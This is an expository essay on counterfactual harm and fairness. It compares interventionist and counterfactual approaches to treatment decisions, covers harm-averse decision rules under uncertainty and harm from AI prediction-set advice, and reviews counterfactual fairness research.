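| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Survive with the drug (trial) | 49% | 49% |
| Survive without the drug (trial) | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug (survey) | 70% | 70% |
| Survive among those who choose it (survey) | 27% | 70% |
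| Survive among those who avoid it (survey) | 70% | 70% |
| Probability of benefit | 28% | 49% |
| Probability of harm | 0 | 21% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (70% of 70%). In the trial, 49% of men survive with the drug, so these choosers account for all of them, and no man who avoids the drug would survive on it. The avoiders who survive without the drug make up 21% of all men (70% of 30%), and the drug would have killed them. In the trial, 21% of men survive without the drug, so these avoiders account for all of them. No chooser would have survived without the drug, so it saves the 49% of men who choose it and survive.

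Women who choose the drug and die make up 51% of all women, the same as the death rate among women given the drug in the trial. Every woman who avoids the drug would therefore survive on it, and the drug harms nobody.

The calculation assumes that people respond to the drug in the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them, and that the trial and the survey sample the same population. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, find the second assumption implausible. They cite the TARGET study of osteoarthritis, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts of the study had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed at the start, and patients given lumiracoxib had different outcomes in each part. The populations sampled by a trial and a survey are likely to differ more.

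The data allow a partial check, because the share of all people who both choose the drug and survive can't exceed the trial's survival rate with the drug. The men's data barely meet this limit. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived instead of 70%, the two studies would have contradicted each other.

### Maximising survival or limiting harm

Dawid and Senn's main objection is that doctors don't need these probabilities. Dawid and Senn would treat a patient if the drug raises the chance of survival for people with the same known characteristics. This rule uses only interventional probabilities, and no other rule based on the same information saves more people. They compare it with a rule that gives the drug only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm. For men, the probability of benefit is 49% and the probability of harm is 21%, so the second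 rule withholds the drug, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) come to a similar conclusion in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, which contrasts an interventionist approach, which compares the results of each action, with a counterfactual one, which also considers what would have happened to the same patient otherwise. They observe that when the outcome is death, the policy the counterfactual approach identifies as best will in general let more people die. They also doubt some supporters' claim that the counterfactual approach naturally fits medical ethics and legal practice.

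An interventionist can still recognise harm when a treatment lowers the survival rate of a group that doctors can identify. In the men's data, the drug cuts survival among avoiders from 70% to 0% and raises it among choosers from 0% to 70%. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows his answer, achieves 70% survival without calculating a probability of harm. Dawid and Senn show that in the special cases where combining the data fixes the probability of harm exactly, knowing a patient's preference makes the outcome of at least one option certain. Watson and Beckers cite a related result by Sarvet and Stensrud, which implies that the combined data can prove that a drug harms someone only if the drug lowers average survival among the choosers or the avoiders.

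Mueller and Pearl's best reply is that researchers can use the probability of harm to decide which groups to study further. The trial alone gives no reason to study men and women separately, but the combined data suggest that some characteristic separates the men whom the drug saves from those whom it kills. If doctors could identify the second group and withhold the drug from them, 70% of men would survive, which is 21 percentage points more than if every man were treated. This gain always equals the probability of harm, so the probability of harm measures how many more lives a perfect test could save. Among women it is 0, so no test could improve on treating them all. Dawid and Senn could accept this use of the number, since the aim is still to save as many people as possible.

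Giving harm extra weight is harder to justify when no such test exists. Mueller and Pearl return to the drug with a 10% death rate in both groups and suppose that it also relieves pain. If it has no other effect, they say, everyone would want it, but if it saves 10% and kills 10%, people with mild pain would be afraid to take it. Yet a patient who can't tell how the drug would affect him has a 90% chance of survival whether or not he takes it, and the drug relieves his pain. He would refuse it only if he cared about what might kill him as well as his chance of dying.

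Some people have such preferences, and *Personalized Decision Making* doesn't show that they are irrational or that doctors should adopt them on a patient's behalf. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) examines what principles could support such decisions. In the men's case, though, almost any man who knew only the survival rates would not want the drug withheld from him.

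### The standard rule as zero harm aversion

Beckers and colleagues argue that the two sides use versions of the same rule: treat if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm. Mueller and Pearl don't state an explicit rule, but their remarks suggest one with a positive λ. This is the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues with no treatment as the default. When λ is 0, the result is Dawid and Senn's rule, which is to treat whenever the drug raises average survival.

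The algebra is correct and shows that the choice of λ decides how many lives a doctor would give up to avoid harm, but it only partly reconciles the two sides. When λ is 0, the counterfactual probabilities cancel out, so Dawid and Senn can follow the rule without accepting that those probabilities are meaningful, which Dawid had questioned long before. For any positive λ, the decision may depend on a coupling that nobody knows.

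Watson and Beckers reply that a doctor may not need to know the coupling exactly. The rule recommends treatment whenever the probability of harm is below the average effect divided by λ. In Dawid and Senn's example with the same trial results, the survey leaves the probability of harm anywhere between 0 and 12%, which they present as a failure to identify it. But with λ=2, the weight they use in their comparison, the threshold is 0.28/2 = 14%, so the rule recommends treatment for every value in that range.

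Different survey data can leave the decision undetermined. In Watson and Beckers's own example, 70% of patients choose the drug, and 40% of them recover, compared with 47% of those who avoid it. The table shows how far the data and further assumptions narrow the range of possible values for the harm.

| Data and assumptions | Upper limit on harm | Largest λ that justifies treatment |
|---|---|---|
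| Trial only | 21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 16% | 1.75 |
| The drug lowers nobody's chance of recovery | 11.5% | 2.44 |
| The drug harms nobody | 0 | Any |

For λ=2, the trial and survey alone don't show whether treatment is justified, but adding the assumption in the third row does. This assumption is weaker than the one in the fourth row because it allows for chance. A patient whom the drug makes more likely to recover may still die on it when he would have recovered without it. With this assumption, the trial alone justifies treatment if the average effect is greater than λ/(λ + 4), which is one third for λ=2. The effect here is 28%, so the survey is also needed. As with monotonicity, data can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it.

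Allowing chance in the model also changes what counts as harm. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a pill. In a nondeterministic model with no hidden causes, a patient's outcomes with and without the pill are independent, so a quarter of patients would die with the pill and recover without it. The pill then has a 25% probability of harm, although it changes nobody's chance of recovery. Watson and Beckers suggest using the harm of an ineffective treatment as a reference point when choosing λ. They add that a λ chosen with deterministic models in mind is stricter than its users intended, because it also penalises harm that comes from chance alone.

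## Decision rules that hold for every model consistent with the data

When the data leave the harm of a treatment uncertain, a doctor or an AI agent still has to decide whether to give it. Suppose the outcome is survival, the default is no treatment, and the agent maximises the harm-penalised utility. It should then treat if

p₁ − p₀ > λq,

where p₀ and p₁ are the survival rates without and with treatment, and q is the share of patients whom the treatment kills. In the two-treatments case, the gain in survival is 0.3 and q lies between 0 and 0.2, so the penalty for harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2λ. If λ is at most 1.5, treating is at least as good as not treating under every coupling. If λ is higher, some couplings favour treatment and others don't, so the agent needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty.

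### Penalising the largest possible harm

As a fallback, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper limit on harm, H, which is a worst-case rule. The agent leaves the default for another action only if the gain in expected utility is at least λH. In every model, that gain equals the expected benefit b minus the expected harm h, and h is never more than H. So b − h ≥ λh, which means b ≥ (1 + λ)h. An agent with λ = 1.5 therefore never leaves the default for an action whose expected benefit is less than 2.5 times its expected harm, whichever coupling is true.

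The paper's appendix gives an upper limit on the harm in a single case, but the formula has a ratio upside down and needs correcting before anyone implements the proposal. For a patient who dies after treatment, the limit should be min(1, p₀/(1 − p₁)), which is 1 in the two-treatments case. The printed version uses (1 − p₁)/p₀ and gives 0.4, which is too low because the harm of a death after treatment 2 is 0.5 in the paper's own model.

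The guarantee covers only the comparison with the default. When the agent compares treatments with each other, it gives each one the score

p₁ − λ × min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

This score rises with the survival rate p₁ whatever the value of λ. When the agent treats, it therefore picks the treatment with the highest survival rate, as an agent that ignored harm would. λ affects only whether it treats at all. If treatment 2 saved 80.1% of patients and treatment 1 saved 80%, the agent would choose treatment 2 even with a λ of 1.4.

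The worst-case rule gives treatments 1 and 2 the same score, so it cannot produce the preference for treatment 1 that motivated harm aversion. A less cautious rule that also used only the survival rates wouldn't help. The score depends only on interventional probabilities, so it is the same in every interventionally equivalent model. The rule is therefore safe to use without knowing the coupling, but learning the coupling would not change its scores.

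### Less cautious rules

An agent could instead assume that a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are independent. The harm is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the agent treats if λ is at most 3. If it assumes that the treatment harms nobody, it treats for any value of λ.

Another option is minimax regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it is than the best action under the true coupling, and the agent chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Treating has its largest regret, 0.2λ − 0.3, when q is 0.2, and withholding treatment has its largest regret, 0.3, when q is 0. The agent therefore treats unless 0.2λ − 0.3 exceeds 0.3, which happens when λ is greater than 3.

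| Rule | Harm it uses | Largest λ at which it treats | Keeps the permitted ratio under every coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Independence | 0.1 | 3 | No |
| Minimax regret | 0.1 | 3 | No |
| Zero harm | 0 | No limit | No |

The last column shows what an agent gives up by being less cautious. With λ=3, the agent should require four units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm. If the true q is 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.5 and the ratio is only 2.5, yet both the independence rule and minimax regret allow the treatment.

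Minimax regret and the independence rule agree here only because half of untreated patients survive. Minimax regret uses the midpoint of the interval for harm, whereas independence uses p₀ × (1 − p₁). If 30% survived untreated and 60% survived treated, the gain in survival would still be 0.3, but the highest λ that favors treatment would be 2 under minimax regret, 2.5 under independence and 1 under the worst-case rule.

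These rules come from classical decision theory. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, applies several of them to a related problem, in which hidden confounding leaves even the average effect of an action uncertain. He associates assuming the best with an optimist, assuming the worst with a pessimist, and minimax regret with an "opportunist". He notes that minimax regret without randomising is the same as giving equal weight to the best and worst cases, which is why it uses the midpoint. In his data on the schooling and wages of young American men, the optimist's rule recommends that one man continue his education beyond high school, while the other two rules recommend against it.

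Cui also considers agents that randomise. In the two-treatments case, an agent with λ above 1.5 can reduce its largest regret by treating each patient with probability 1.5/λ. With λ=3, it treats half of them, which reduces its largest regret from 0.3 to 0.15. A hospital might find this hard to explain to untreated patients.

### The choice of comparison

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) places several of these rules in one framework. The decision maker assigns one weight to saving a patient who would otherwise have died and another to killing a patient who would otherwise have lived. Weights of 1 and 1 + λ reproduce the harm-penalised utility. The method then searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a reference policy.

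The result depends on the reference policy. If the reference is treating nobody, the method gives the worst-case rule of Richens and colleagues. If it is the best policy that someone who knew the coupling could choose, the method gives minimax regret. If it is treating everybody and λ is positive, the method gives Dawid and Senn's rule, which is to treat whenever treatment raises average survival. So an analyst who wants to prepare for the worst case can end up with a very cautious rule or with one that ignores harm.

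The default action matters just as much. Suppose the treatment is standard care, so the hospital makes it the default. The harm of withholding it is the share of patients who survive only with treatment, which lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Withholding it lowers average survival and also does harm, so the agent treats for every λ. With the same trial and λ=2, an agent using the worst-case rule gives the treatment if it is standard care and withholds it if it is new. Some caution about new treatments is reasonable, but here the caution comes entirely from the default, since both hospitals have equally good evidence about survival.

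Ben-Michael and colleagues try their rules on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a tube into the pulmonary artery. They use records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. Doctors did not assign the procedure at random, so the analysis assumes that the patients' recorded characteristics account for any relevant differences between the two groups. On average, the procedure raised mortality within 30 days by an estimated 4.5 percentage points, although it appeared to help some patients.

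When harm and benefit have equal weight, a simple version of their rule gives the procedure to patients who have no do-not-resuscitate order and whose estimated chance of surviving two months is below 50%. As the weight on harm rises to twice the weight on benefit (λ=1), the worst-case rule lowers this cut-off until nobody receives the procedure. Minimax regret changes the decisions less. In a further analysis with more clinical variables, treating almost nobody could deny useful treatment to as many as 25% of patients, while treating almost everybody could harm as many as 30%. The true shares could be much lower.

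*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* criticizes the counterfactual approach for this variety of rules. The rules can recommend different decisions no matter how large the study is, so the investigator has to make an additional subjective choice that someone who only compares survival rates avoids. The objection is fair when the rules disagree. But in the two-treatments case they all recommend treatment if λ is at most 1.5, and an investigator can check this before choosing a rule.

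### Narrowing the interval

Knowing more about patients can reduce the uncertainty itself. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the fraction negatively affected, the share of people for whom a change turns a good outcome into a bad one (q in the hospital example). He calculates the limits separately for people with the same recorded characteristics, then averages them. He assumes that among such people, which treatment they receive is unrelated to how they would respond to it.

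Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the two-treatments case into two equal groups:

| Blood test | Survive untreated | Survive treated | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Negative | 10% | 80% | 0 to 10% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 5% to 15% |

The interval for all patients shrinks from 0–20% to 5–15%, so the worst-case rule now allows the hospital to treat everyone as long as λ is at most 2. But treating only patients who test negative raises overall survival to 85%, and the worst-case rule allows this policy for any λ up to 7. The test helps more by showing whom to treat than by narrowing the interval. Dawid and Senn would recommend the same policy without considering harm.

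Kallus proves that the data determine the exact share only if, for almost every combination of characteristics, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two actions. Otherwise, adding more people to the study cannot remove all the uncertainty. He also provides a way to estimate the limits. In a large randomised trial, the estimated limits remain valid despite errors in predicting how different people respond, though these errors make them wider than necessary.

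Kallus's case study uses a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling. The outcome is whether they found work within six months. A switch from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average employment rate. Without information about individual characteristics, the data are compatible with the switch harming nobody. Once Kallus includes those characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed is above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people who would have found work with private counselling would not find it with public counselling.

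This finding depends less on counterfactuals than it seems. The lower limit is positive only if the switch reduces the employment rate of some group with shared characteristics, which a comparison of group averages would also reveal. The upper limit adds to that comparison by showing how many people the switch could harm even in groups that benefit on average.

### Outcomes with more than two values

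Kallus also derives limits for outcomes such as symptom scores. For the aripiprazole trials, suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points with and without the drug, and that the drug improves the average by 10.4 points. Under his formula, the share of patients who do worse on the drug could then be anything from 0 to 79%. At the upper end, most patients do slightly worse on the drug, while a minority improve a lot.

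The number of harmed patients and the expected harm are greatest under different couplings. Expected harm peaks at 11 points when the drug reverses the patients' ranks. Only about 40% of patients then do worse, but their losses are large. An agent trying to limit harm must therefore decide whether to count harmed patients or add up their losses.

The worst-case rule is so cautious in this example that, with an average gain of 10.4 points and a possible harm of 11 points, it rules out the drug at every dose once λ exceeds about 0.9. In the original dose study, even λ=100 lowered the dose by only 2 mg, mainly because of its assumed coupling. Measurement error makes the real threshold somewhat higher than 0.9, but a hospital following the worst-case rule could still reject an effective drug because of an implausible reversal of ranks.

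### Limiting the harm of AI advice

An AI system can also do harm by advising people badly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give a human expert a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and require the expert to choose from it. For example, a dermatologist might see three possible diagnoses instead of sixteen. A shortlist can make the task easier, but the expert cannot give the right answer if the shortlist leaves it out. The system causes harm in a case if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

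When the shortlist leaves out the right answer, the expert is certain to be wrong. If they would have been right alone, that counts as harm under every coupling, and researchers can estimate how often it happens from answers that experts gave without the system. When the shortlist contains the right answer, an expert might still be distracted into a mistake they would not have made alone. How often this happens depends on the coupling, so Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions:

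- **Counterfactual monotonicity.** An expert who would choose the right answer from a longer list would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it. Harm then comes only from leaving out the right answer, so its average is identifiable. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it compares what the same expert would do with two lists in the same situation.
- **Interventional monotonicity.** Shortening the list without removing the right answer never lowers the probability that experts get it right. Researchers can test this by giving different lists to different people. The assumption provides an upper limit on the average harm but not an exact value.

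When the shortlist contains the right answer, experts make no more mistakes with it than they would alone, under interventional monotonicity. Harm requires a mistake with the shortlist, so in these cases it can't be more common than the mistakes experts would make alone. Adding the harm from cases where the shortlist omits the right answer gives the upper limit on total harm.

This limit can be far too high. In one set of test images, people working alone answered incorrectly about 23% of the time. A shortlist containing every possible answer would change nothing and so do no harm, but the formula would give it an upper limit of 23%. Straitouri and colleagues also report that the gap between the lower and upper limits is often large.

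Under counterfactual monotonicity, their method can keep the average harm below a level α that the designer chooses. It uses a calibration set, a collection of n past cases in which experts answered without help. For each possible setting of the system, it counts the cases in which an expert was right but the shortlist would have left out the right answer. It accepts a setting if

(number of such cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

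With 99 past cases and α=5%, it accepts at most four. The guarantee holds on average over new cases and over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. It doesn't protect every group of patients equally, and it can fail if the new cases differ from the old ones.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs that people sorted into 16 categories. One dataset contains 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another contains 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used shortlists. The method usually kept the estimated harm below the chosen limit, though it often rejected settings that would have been safe. With a limit of 1%, the settings that made people most accurate caused more harm than the limit allowed.

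They also found that every system that shortened the list did some harm. This result doesn't depend on counterfactual monotonicity, because it comes from cases in which the person had chosen the right answer alone and the shortlist left it out. The estimated totals do depend on that assumption, because they count no harm from shortlists that contain the right answer.

### Harm over a series of actions

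Many AI agents take one action after another, so their designers need to add up harm over time. Richens and colleagues propose a harm-averse version of the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to calculate the value of an action. In simplified notation, the value of action a in state s is

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [R − λh + γ × (value of continuing from s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. R is the immediate reward, h is the harm at this step, and γ determines how much future rewards count. To calculate h, the agent compares its immediate reward with the reward that the default action would have brought in the same state.

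This comparison misses delayed harm. Suppose treatment 2 weakens allergic patients in the first week and kills them in the second, by which time no treatment can save them. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the patient is alive after two weeks. In the first week there is no reward under any action, so h is 0. In the second week the default action can't save the patient either, so h is 0 again. The agent still loses the reward for a patient who dies, but harm aversion adds no further penalty. Treatments 1 and 2 therefore have the same value even if the agent knows the full causal model.

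Designers could fix this by comparing each patient's whole course of treatment with what would have happened under standard care. But this makes the coupling even less certain. Suppose 99% of patients survive each month under both the agent's treatment and standard care. The harm over one month is at most 1%. After three years, 30% of patients have died under either policy, and the harm could be anything from 0 to 30%.

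A wider interval doesn't always change the decision, because benefits can accumulate too. If 99.2% of patients survive each month under the agent's treatment, the worst-case rule allows it for λ up to 0.25 when judged over one month and up to 0.21 when judged over three years. The rule is much stricter when the agent acts only once. If the agent gives the better treatment for one month and then returns to standard care, survival after three years rises by only 0.14 percentage points, while the possible harm is still 30%, so the rule allows the treatment only if λ is below about 0.005.

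To avoid this, designers can assume that a patient who would reach the same state under both actions would have the same future from then on. The later deaths then cancel out of the comparison, and only the first month can add to the calculated harm. The assumption is reasonable if the recorded state includes everything that the first month's treatment could have changed. If it shows only whether the patient is alive, it leaves out any lasting side effects, and the calculated harm could be too low.

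## Counterfactual fairness and its identification problem

Researchers studying algorithmic discrimination encountered structural underdetermination several years before Richens and colleagues defined harm. Universities and lenders use programs to predict how applicants will perform, and many people think these predictions should not depend on protected attributes such as race and sex. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group.

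### The definition

Let G be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1, let T stand for the person's other recorded features, and let Ŷ be the prediction. Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁ are the predictions the person would receive as a member of each group. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every prediction y and all features t,

P(Ŷ₁=y | G=0, T=t) = P(Ŷ₀=y | G=0, T=t),

and the same holds for people in group 1. We check this with the usual three steps for computing a counterfactual, changing the person's group instead of an action. Kusner and colleagues relate the definition to actual causation, since the protected attribute should not cause the prediction in any individual case.

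Removing the protected attribute from a predictor's inputs is not enough to make it fair. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both colour and race is fair, because it subtracts the effect of race on colour and leaves only the part due to aggression. A predictor may therefore need to use the protected attribute to be fair.

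### The coins as applicants

The coin models apply here with the applicant's group G in place of the action and T in place of the outcome, where T is now a single test that applicants pass (1) or fail (0). A university predicts success for everyone who passes, so Ŷ=T. The predictor is fair to everyone in Model A, where an applicant's group doesn't affect the test result, and unfair to everyone in Model B, where changing any applicant's group would reverse their result.

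The university cannot determine which model is true from any data or experiment on G and T. In both models, half of each group passes, so the predictor also satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups. Kusner and colleagues warn that equal average effects are compatible with strong discrimination against half the population and in favour of the other half, as happens in Model B. They also advise treating structural equations as provisional conjectures.

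The models also disagree about which predictor the university should use instead:

| Who receives a positive prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | Fair | Unfair to everyone |
| Those who pass in group 0 and those who fail in group 1 | Unfair to everyone | Fair |
| Everyone | Fair | Fair |

In Model A, fairness requires the same prediction for a pass in either group, and likewise for a fail. In Model B, it requires the same prediction for a pass in one group as for a fail in the other. A predictor that is fair in both models must therefore make the same prediction for all four combinations of group and test result, so it cannot use the test result.

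### Using only what the attribute cannot affect

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Such variables keep their values when the attribute changes, so the result holds under every coupling, but finding enough such variables is difficult.

Kusner and colleagues tried to predict first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, entrance exam score and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex affected all the academic measures, so they could use none of them directly and had to make stronger assumptions. One model includes a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, which is independent of race and sex and influences every score. Another treats each score as an average for the student's race and sex plus an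 individual error, and predicts first-year grades from these errors.

A predictor that used everything, including race and sex, had a root-mean-square error of 0.873. The error was 0.929 with the knowledge model and 0.918 with the individual errors, so if the assumptions were right, making the predictor fair raised the error by about 5 or 6%.

The individual-error model assumes that a student would be equally far above or below the average in any group, which the survey cannot confirm. The textbook equation in De Lara's dose example makes a similar assumption. Kusner and colleagues also used the knowledge model to test the ordinary predictors for fairness, by simulating how each student's scores would have differed if the student's race or sex had been different. The predictions shifted with race but hardly with sex, though this result depends on the knowledge model.

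### Approximate fairness in several models

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) looked for predictors that are roughly fair in several candidate models at once. They note that exact fairness becomes harder to achieve with each added model, until only constant predictors remain. Their relaxed definition lets a prediction change by up to ε when the protected attribute changes. In models where the counterfactual features are uncertain, the change may exceed ε with probability at most δ.

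With the coins and ε=0.1, the university could give everyone who passes a score of 0.55 and everyone who fails a score of 0.45. These scores are exactly fair in Model A and within the tolerance in Model B. But if the university scores both groups by the same rule, passing can raise a score by at most 0.1, however well the test predicts success.

Russell and colleagues train a predictor by adding a penalty to its prediction error for each model in which its predictions change by more than ε. They tried this on the law school data with the knowledge and individual-error models, comparing only black and white students. They used the smallest penalty that met the fairness requirement for 95% of people in both models, and found that prediction error rose as they reduced ε. They also predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Even with a small δ, their predictors were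 clearly more accurate than a constant predictor.

Russell and colleagues decided against averaging over the models, because an averaged prediction could still be very unfair in one of them. The worst-case harm rules rest on similar reasoning. However, their method protects people only if whoever lists the models includes the true one. In both law school models, a hidden quality that raises a student's scores in one group also raises them in the other. Neither model resembles Model B, so meeting the requirement in both is little evidence of fairness if group membership reverses the effect of that quality.

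### Limits on unfairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, which shares its main title with Kusner and colleagues' paper, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) calculate how unfair a predictor could be, without assuming particular equations. They start from records and a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and ask how often people with a given profile would receive a positive decision if they belonged to the other group. They show that this rate is unidentifiable if and only if the profile includes a feature that the protected attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. In the coin example, the university can work out the rate for group 0 as a whole, but not for members of group 0 who failed the test.

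For unidentifiable cases, they derived upper and lower limits by giving the affected features whichever values make a positive decision most or least likely. They checked these limits on artificial data from a model they had built, so they knew the true answers. The table shows how much the rate of positive decisions would change if people with each profile moved to the advantaged group.

| Profile | Lower limit | Upper limit | True change |
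|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| 3 | −0.082 | 0.147 | −0.038 |
| 4 | 0.145 | 0.374 | 0.145 |

If we tolerate a change of 0.05 in either direction, the decisions are unfair to people with profiles 1, 2 and 4 in every model that fits the data. For profile 3, the limits don't determine whether the decisions are unfair.

Wu and colleagues then trained predictors on the same data, using a standard classifier called a support vector machine, and compared four approaches:

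| Approach | Accuracy | Largest true change for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 65.8% | 1.00 |
| Only variables that the attribute does not affect | 56.6% | 0 |
| Individual errors, as in the law school study | 62.5% | 0.65 |
| Limits on unfairness | 62.5% | 0.05 |

The third approach would be fair if its equations were right, but they were wrong here, and for one profile the rate of positive predictions would change by 65 percentage points. The fourth was equally accurate and stayed within the tolerance. On real income records, with sex as the protected attribute, the limits reduced accuracy more, from 77.4% with no fairness requirement to 69.4%. Accuracy was 66.9% with only unaffected variables.

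These limits can be wider than necessary, because they ignore how common each value of a feature is. Suppose 50% of group 0 and 90% of group 1 pass a test, nothing confounds group and result, and a university again predicts success for everyone who passes. For an applicant in group 0 who failed, the method allows the probability of a positive prediction in group 1 to be anything from 0 to 1. But at most 50% of applicants would pass in both groups, so at least 40% would pass only in group 1. They make up at least four fifths of the 50% who would fail in group 0, so the probability is at least 0.8. *PC-Fairness* (2019) obtains tighter limits than Wu and colleagues by solving an optimisation problem, and also covers unfairness along selected causal paths. *Partial Identification Approach* (2025) gives an algorithm that can bound any counterfactual measure of fairness from categorical records,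 without assuming a particular form for the equations.

For the coins, no method can do better than 0 to 1, because Models A and B reach the two ends of the interval.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019), by Kilbertus and colleagues, examines what happens when there are hidden common causes that the causal model assumes away. An analyst specifies an amount of confounding, and the method estimates the largest change in counterfactual fairness that this amount could produce. Even with a lot of confounding, predictors trained to be fair lost less fairness than standard ones. This analysis addresses uncertainty about confounding, which links the noise of different variables. The uncertainty in the coin example is about the coupling, which links the results that one person would have in different groups. Models A and B contain no confounding, so ruling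 it out would not show whether the university's predictor is fair.

### Whether fairness reduces to equal rates

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the counterfactual definition adds little to a comparison of groups. They prove that if people's hidden characteristics are independent of the protected attribute, every counterfactually fair predictor gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. This is because changing someone's group would never alter their prediction, and both groups have the same mix of hidden characteristics.

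Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that a predictor satisfying demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They treat the prediction itself as the person's hidden characteristic, so changing the attribute changes neither. They acknowledge that this works because they can "build a causal model of our choice". For the university that admits everyone who passes, the modification makes the test result a fixed trait of the applicant. This amounts to choosing Model A, so it offers no reassurance to an applicant who suspects that Model B is true.

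Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition of counterfactual fairness, makes this objection in general form in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. The example is a predictor that measures how many standard deviations a person's score is above their group's average. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores that one person would have in the two groups, which the data don't determine.

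If ρ=1, an applicant one standard deviation above her group's average would also be one standard deviation above average in the other group, and the prediction is fair. If ρ=0.6, her expected position there is only 0.6 standard deviations above average, and her actual position could vary widely around that. If ρ=−1, she would be one standard deviation below average. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, here that ρ=1. He is right about this, and the coins are a simpler counterexample.

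Silva adds that a counterfactually fair predictor can violate parity when the attribute is not independent of other causes. For instance, a child's race doesn't affect how much their parents earned before the birth, so a predictor based on those earnings is counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race, but it may still give one race fewer positive predictions. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone troubled by such a case should reconsider which attributes to protect.

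As with monotonicity, data can refute counterfactual fairness but cannot establish it. Unequal rates can refute it when the independence assumption is reasonable. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers the textbook example of the University of California, Berkeley, where women in the 1970s had a lower overall admission rate than men. It proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in models of this example without confounding, so a valid test for parity is also a valid test for counterfactual fairness. But it notes that demographic parity is vulnerable to Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in overall rates can vanish or reverse within each department. Women may have had a lower overall rate because they applied to more competitive departments, even if no department discriminated. Kusner and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific definition,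 similar to path-specific harm, that lets an analyst treat the choice of department as a legitimate influence.

### Comparison with harm

Changing the coupling in the coin models reverses the verdicts on both fairness and harm, even though the data stay the same. A predictor is fair in both coin models only if it ignores the test, just as a factual objective can avoid strict harm in every environment only if it always prefers the default action.

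But counterfactual fairness and harm use the coupling differently. Counterfactual fairness compares two distributions of predictions for people with the same features. Suppose a lender approves applicants by tossing a fair coin. Everyone has a 50% chance of approval whatever their group, so the lender is counterfactually fair in every model. However, the probability that a rejected applicant would have received the loan had she belonged to the other group could be anything from 0 to 1, because it depends on the joint distribution of the actual toss and the imagined one. The harm formula also depends on such a joint distribution, because it conditions on the outcome that occurred.

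Kusner and colleagues considered definitions closer to harm. One requires the actual and counterfactual predictions to match with certainty, but they doubted that separate random draws for the two groups would be unfair. Another conditions on the prediction the person received, which they thought suited assessing existing decisions better than designing new predictors. Silva calls the cases in which equal distributions conceal unequal individual predictions "essentially useless scenarios". That is reasonable for most predictors, because the recorded features determine the prediction. A patient's recorded features seldom determine whether he survives, so the distinction between equal distributions and equal individual outcomes often matters in medicine.

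If we leave features out of the comparison and ask only about group 0 as a whole, the fairness result no longer depends on the coupling. In both coin models, half the group's members would receive a positive prediction if they were all in group 0, and half would if they were all in group 1. But this comparison loses the protection for individuals that Kusner and colleagues wanted. Expected harm, by contrast, depends on the coupling even when we know nothing about individual patients. With no treatment as the default, treating everyone has an expected harm of 0 in Model A and ½ in Model B.

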